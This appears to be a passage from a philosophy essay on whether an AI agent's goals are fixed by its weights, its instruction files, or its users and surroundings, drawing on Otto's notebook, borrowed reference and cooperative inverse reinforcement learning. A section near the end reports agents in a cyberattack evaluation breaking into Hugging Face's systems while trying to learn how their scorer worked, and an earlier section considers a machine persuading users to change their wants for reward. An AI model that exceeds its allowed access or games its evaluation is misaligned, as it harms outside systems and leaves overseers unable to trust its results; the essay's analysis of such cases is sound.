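When N is 10, this is about 1%, so the system nearly always recommends an operation. When N is 10,000, it is over 99.99%, so the system nearly always recommends cleaning. Someone who knew how the language model proposes plans and how the classifier scores them could have predicted this change, but someone who had only watched the system choose among ten plans probably would not have. Belrose and Pope are right that the classifier's objective is not by itself the goal of the whole system, but we still need that objective to explain what the system does.

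An internalist can accept either reduction, since duplicates have the same mechanisms and would behave the same way in the same situations. But Belrose and Pope add that a system that behaves well wherever it is likely to find itself is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. This would make the goal depend on the environment, because identical systems may be likely to face different situations. By this standard, the CoinRun agent is aimed at the coin as long as its owners use only levels with the coin at the end, but an identical copy whose owners move the coin around is not.

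## Goals kept in instructions or set by other people's wishes

People usually tell an AI agent what to do in plain language, so we rarely need a probe to find out what it is supposed to be doing. The instruction may be in a prompt, the text a language model receives before it starts to write, or in a file the agent reads at the start of each session. If such an instruction can be part of the agent's goal, part of what carries the goal is outside the network. The goal's content raises a separate problem, because the words "book a table for Maria" have to be about a particular Maria, and the network may never have had any contact with her.

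### Otto and Inga

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares Otto, who looks up the museum's address in his notebook, with Inga, who remembers it. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. An opponent could say that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that we would then have to mention the notebook whenever we explained what he did, which would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory.

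Clark and Chalmers do not think that everything a person writes down is one of her beliefs. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

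They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering. The third seems to matter even for information stored in the brain. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. The names are in his brain, but it would be odd to say that he believes them.

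Otto's notebook can hold aims as well as facts. In Gertler's retelling, his notes remind him that he is going to the museum. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires. They also describe Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street by mistake. We can adapt this to goals by supposing that Otto's note for the afternoon says "museum" and his twin's says "zoo". Before they look at their notes, their brains are the same, but by Clark and Chalmers's reasoning their goals differ.

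The two Ottos will soon walk in different directions, whereas the astronaut and her duplicate made the same movements. Clark and Chalmers call their view active externalism because the notebook affects what Otto does now, so nobody can object that it plays no part in explaining his behaviour. But an internalist can say that the two men share the goal of following their notebooks, and that each acquires a more specific goal when he reads his.

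Tampering makes this reply more convincing for goals than for beliefs. If a prankster changes the museum's address, Otto will arrive at the wrong street and notice the mistake. If the prankster changes "museum" to "zoo", Otto may go to the zoo and never find out, but we would still say that the prankster had kept him from what he wanted. If the note had simply been his goal, the prankster would have given him a new goal and he would have achieved it. So a note seems to carry Otto's goal only if what is written in it is there because he chose it, which is Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition.

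### An agent with files

Language-model agents depend on text even more than Otto does. According to *Memorix* (2026), a program called the runtime supplies the text in the model's context window. If the model calls a tool, such as a command that opens a file, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and lets the model continue. Many projects also contain rule files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tell the agent how to work and what to avoid. The runtime adds these files in full before the model does anything.

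A rule file therefore meets the first two conditions better than Otto's notebook, because the agent can't forget to look at it. But a rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder, and an ordinary file matters only if the agent decides to read it. Whether a file meets the third condition depends on the model, which may follow an instruction automatically or refuse it. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because a person usually wrote the file. A note the agent wrote for itself the day before comes closer to meeting it.

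A file that somebody else wrote is more like an order than a memory. People can adopt a goal by accepting an order, and models seem to do something similar. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test of whether an agent intends an outcome, which is to make the outcome certain and see whether the agent still tries to bring it about. OpenAI's GPT-4 told someone who feared a heart attack to call the emergency number. When the researchers stipulated that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 changed its advice, so they concluded that it had intended to get an ambulance there. They add that a prompt can give the model other intentions, such as making the user say "banana". Internalists can accept this, since the prompt affects the model by changing its activations.

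In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer a way to judge whether a goal in a prompt belongs to the agent or only to the person who wrote it. They discuss a simulated town where each character is a language model with a file of memories. One character was described in her file as wanting to plan a Valentine's Day party, and she invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard this kind of sentence in the file as the best candidate for a desire. They contrast such agents with a marionette, which has no desires because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The programmers wanted a party but had no thoughts about whom the character should invite first. By this standard, an agent that works out its own steps is not a marionette, even if somebody else chose its aim.

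### Weights, running model or whole system

Whether two copies of an agent with different instructions are duplicates depends on what we count as the agent.

| What counts as the agent | What belongs to s | Are the two copies duplicates? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The weights alone | Yes |
| The running model | The weights and current activations | Only until it processes the instructions |
| The model with its files | The weights, activations and text | No |

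If the agent is just the weights, externalism is true but uninteresting, because this definition makes the instruction part of the environment even while the network is processing it. If the agent is the running model, copies with different unread files are like the two Ottos before they look in their notebooks. If the agent includes its files, the copies have different goals because they differ internally.

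*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this choice a recurring question and notes that a system can have abilities its model lacks. In one example, adding explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, into reasonable play. Chalmers has considered narrower candidates, which Congdon (2025) lists in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* as the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread, which follows a conversation across a sequence of machines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has real ones.

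Chalmers's answer seems right for goals that come from instructions. Thousands of users may share one set of weights, and it would be strange to say that the weights want to book a table, cancel a table and write a poem. The weights make the model generally ready to follow instructions, and perhaps give it some standing preferences of its own. Researchers who searched only the weights would not find the goal of a particular conversation. They could find it stated in the prompt, but they would still have to work out what the words were about.

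### What makes 550 a credit score?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever introduce the problem with a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage. A network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and every calculation that produced the score. This doesn't answer her question, because a network of the same design could have learned to predict people's politics or favourite films. SmartCredit's designers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases.

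Cappelen and Dever conclude that what an AI system's states mean depends partly on facts outside the system. They also think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on people, and propose more general versions. They suggest that a system can use a name to refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. When several interpretations are possible, they recommend choosing between them based on what an interpreter could come to know.

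A thought experiment about duplicate networks supports externalists about content. Suppose another company trained an identical network on the same lists of numbers but took its target scores from a survey of voting intentions, and every score happened to match. The two networks would have the same weights, but a score of 550 would be about debt in the first and voting in the second. An internalist might reply that the score means something only to the people who read it, though this is easier to say about a scoring program than about an agent that acts on what it reads.

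### Borrowed reference

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she had never heard of him before and believes nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she borrowed his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can also refer this way, because its training text comes from a community that used the words to talk about things. Burge's arthritis patient depended on his community in a similar way.

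Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how far a model could produce meaningful text without any beliefs or intentions. A photocopied page of a Shakespeare biography refers to him because the original does, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. But models also write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with others from its training data. If it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", the new sentence is false but still means something, because the program preserves the original's structure. A program that picked words at random might also produce a sensible sentence, but only by chance, like sand blown into the shape of letters.

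This account has trouble with new names for new things. An agent might create a file, call it "heron", and write itself a note to finish heron by Friday. Nobody in its training data used "heron" for that file, so the agent had no reference to borrow. Lederman and Mahowald say that such cases would be easy to explain if models had intentions. They add that models have intentions if interpretationists are right that having intentions is just behaving in ways that intentions explain well. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also denies that a model's names refer through chains of human communication, but gives designers' intentions a role instead.

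### Does a model mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all these accounts. Their argument is short:

1. A use of words has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models cannot have such intentions.
3. So what they write has no meaning.

They support the first step with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she thinks she sees the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita's remark is false. So "bat" meant the animal, as she intended, although her listeners had good reason to think she meant the cricket bat. Borrowing a name's reference also requires an intention. As Saul Kripke observed, someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

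For the second step, they argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial encoding. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates the numbers for a word using the words around it, so by the later layers "bat" can be encoded differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a deeper argument that does not depend on this. Imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members wrote the same strings of words as we do, a model that learned from them would have the same weights as one that learned from us. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. But an externalist would expect this result. The two models are internally identical but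 have different histories, so if content depends on history, their words can differ in meaning. The example shows that weights alone do not determine meaning, which both sides already accept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the text seems meaningful because we pretend a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning. We would read an ant's trail the same way if it happened to form a sentence.

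### Two Marias

These disagreements affect what an agent is after when its goal is in words. Suppose that two users type "Book a table for Maria" into identical agents with identical files. One user means Maria Rossi and the other Maria Lund. If the agents take over the reference of their users' words, then before either has learned anything more:

G(s, first user) = a table for Maria Rossi

G(s, second user) = a table for Maria Lund

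Counting the files as part of the agent doesn't help the internalist here, because all the text is the same. The case has the same structure as the astronaut's, with the user in place of the planet.

The example also suggests a change to Cappelen and Dever's rule for names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one encoding for "Muhammad", a name millions of people share. If the name's main source in the training data was a famous boxer, then under the rule the model would refer to him even while telling another Muhammad his credit score. When a name appears in an instruction, it would make more sense to trace it to the person who has just used it.

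Hattiangadi and Schoubye would agree that the users' words refer to the two women, since the users intended them to, but they must deny that the agents have goals about either woman. In their view, if models intend anything, they intend to predict the next piece of text. But an agent that booked a table and one that cancelled it would both have this intention, so it can't explain why they act differently. An agent that telephones the restaurant and checks the booking also has more contact with the world than a model that only reads old text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that causal contact alone does not make one thing represent another.

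Combined with the conditions for Otto's notebook, their view oddly implies that neither a file the user wrote nor a note the agent wrote for itself would be a good example of a goal that the agent keeps in writing. The user's file has a clear meaning, but the agent did not put it there. The agent's note comes closer to meeting the fourth condition, but on their view it means nothing.

### Doing what the user wants

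Some instructions, such as "do what the user wants" or "follow the doctor's advice", don't specify an outcome, only where to find one. A machine can have such a goal before it knows what would satisfy it.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues gave a mathematical version, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward:

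R(x, a_H, a_M; θ)

Here x is the situation, a_H and a_M are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. The human also benefits if the machine learns quickly, so it may be best for her to teach it rather than just act as she normally would.

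For example, a machine assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting coffee and a 40% probability to her wanting tea. The right drink scores +1 and the wrong one −1. Asking her subtracts 0.1 from the score because it interrupts her, but she always answers correctly.

bring coffee: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

bring tea: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

So the machine should ask. More generally, if the more likely drink has probability p and asking reduces the payoff by c, acting at once is worth 2p − 1 and asking is worth 1 − c. Asking is better whenever p is less than 1 − c/2, a threshold of 95% in this case. A machine that was certain from the start would never ask, even if it was wrong.

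We can now run the duplicate test on two such machines, just switched on in different kitchens. Ann wants coffee and Ben wants tea, but neither has said or done anything yet, and both machines assign the same probabilities. An externalist will say that one machine's goal is for Ann to have coffee and the other's is for Ben to have tea. If both bring coffee, only Ann's machine achieves its goal.

The internalist will reply that both machines want the same thing, "what my user wants", and differ only in what would provide it. This seems right about the drinks. When Ben asks for tea, his machine learns how to achieve the goal it already had, like someone who wants to send a letter and finds out the address.

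But "my user" has the same ambiguity as "the Evening Star". Suppose we exchanged the machines overnight. If Ann's old machine would serve whoever was in the kitchen, the case for a shared goal is good. If it would try to get back to Ann because it had learned to look after her in particular, as the astronaut wanted to reach a particular planet, then its goal concerns her and its duplicate's goal concerns Ben. The machine's dispositions determine which kind of goal it has, and in the second case its surroundings determine whom the goal is about. What that person wants may also depend on the environment, as with Larry's bequest to arthritis research.

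The game also assumes that the human knows what she wants. The therapist's client would tell a machine that she wanted better pay, and it would find her a well-paid job that she would leave within the year. Someone learning to love music knows that she wants something but cannot yet say what. A machine that watched either of them for long enough might do better than one that asked. But if some of a person's wants are unsettled, θ has no correct value for the machine to discover.

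It is also unclear whether the machine should satisfy the wants its user has now or those she will have later. Suppose it could talk any user into wanting coffee, with a penalty of 0.05 for doing so. Persuading her and then serving coffee is worth 0.95, more than asking, if only her want when she drinks it counts, but only 0.15 if her original want counts. The 2016 game avoids this problem by holding θ fixed.

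### Looking for the standard of success

An agent can also direct its efforts at a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, investigated. Its report the next month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

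If that is right, these agents were seeking success by a standard they did not yet know. Someone who steals an answer key already knows that matching it will count as success, whereas an agent that wants to know how the scorer works may still be trying to find out what counts. In that respect, it resembles the machine that asks about coffee and tea, since both are looking for what determines whether they have succeeded. But the drinks machine's standard is what its user wants, so asking her is a way of helping her. These agents seem to have taken their standard from the scorer, and what scores well may be very different from what the people who wrote the scorer wanted.

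We can describe this goal in the same two ways as the drinks machines' goals. If two identical agents faced different scorers, an externalist could say they were after different results, while an internalist could say they both wanted whatever their scorer would count as success. The internalist's description is more useful for preventing another break-in, because we can predict from it that both agents will look for information about their scorers. The externalist's description helps us predict what each agent would do once it had that information.

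METR's finding is about what seemed to motivate the agents, so it does not settle how they represented their aim. They may have wanted a high score and studied the scorer to get one, or training may have left them with a habit of investigating how someone will judge their work. Giving an agent full details of the scorer at the start would be one way to distinguish these explanations. An agent that wanted only a high score would then have no reason to investigate further, but one with the habit might continue.

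### Satisfied desires

Whatever fixes the content of an agent's goals may also fix what would benefit the agent. On one leading theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if this theory is true, some existing language agents may have welfare, and that an agent need not be conscious to have it. They do not claim to have proved that any AI system has welfare, but they think the possibility is serious enough to call for great caution. If they are right, the character who wanted a Valentine's Day party would benefit if the party took place, but not if someone merely added a false memory of it to her file. Of the two agents with the same prompt, only one would benefit from a table for Maria Rossi. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, it is doubtful that either could benefit, since neither would have a desire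 about any Maria. If an agent's desires are sentences in a file, someone could change what is good for the agent by editing the file, without changing the network.
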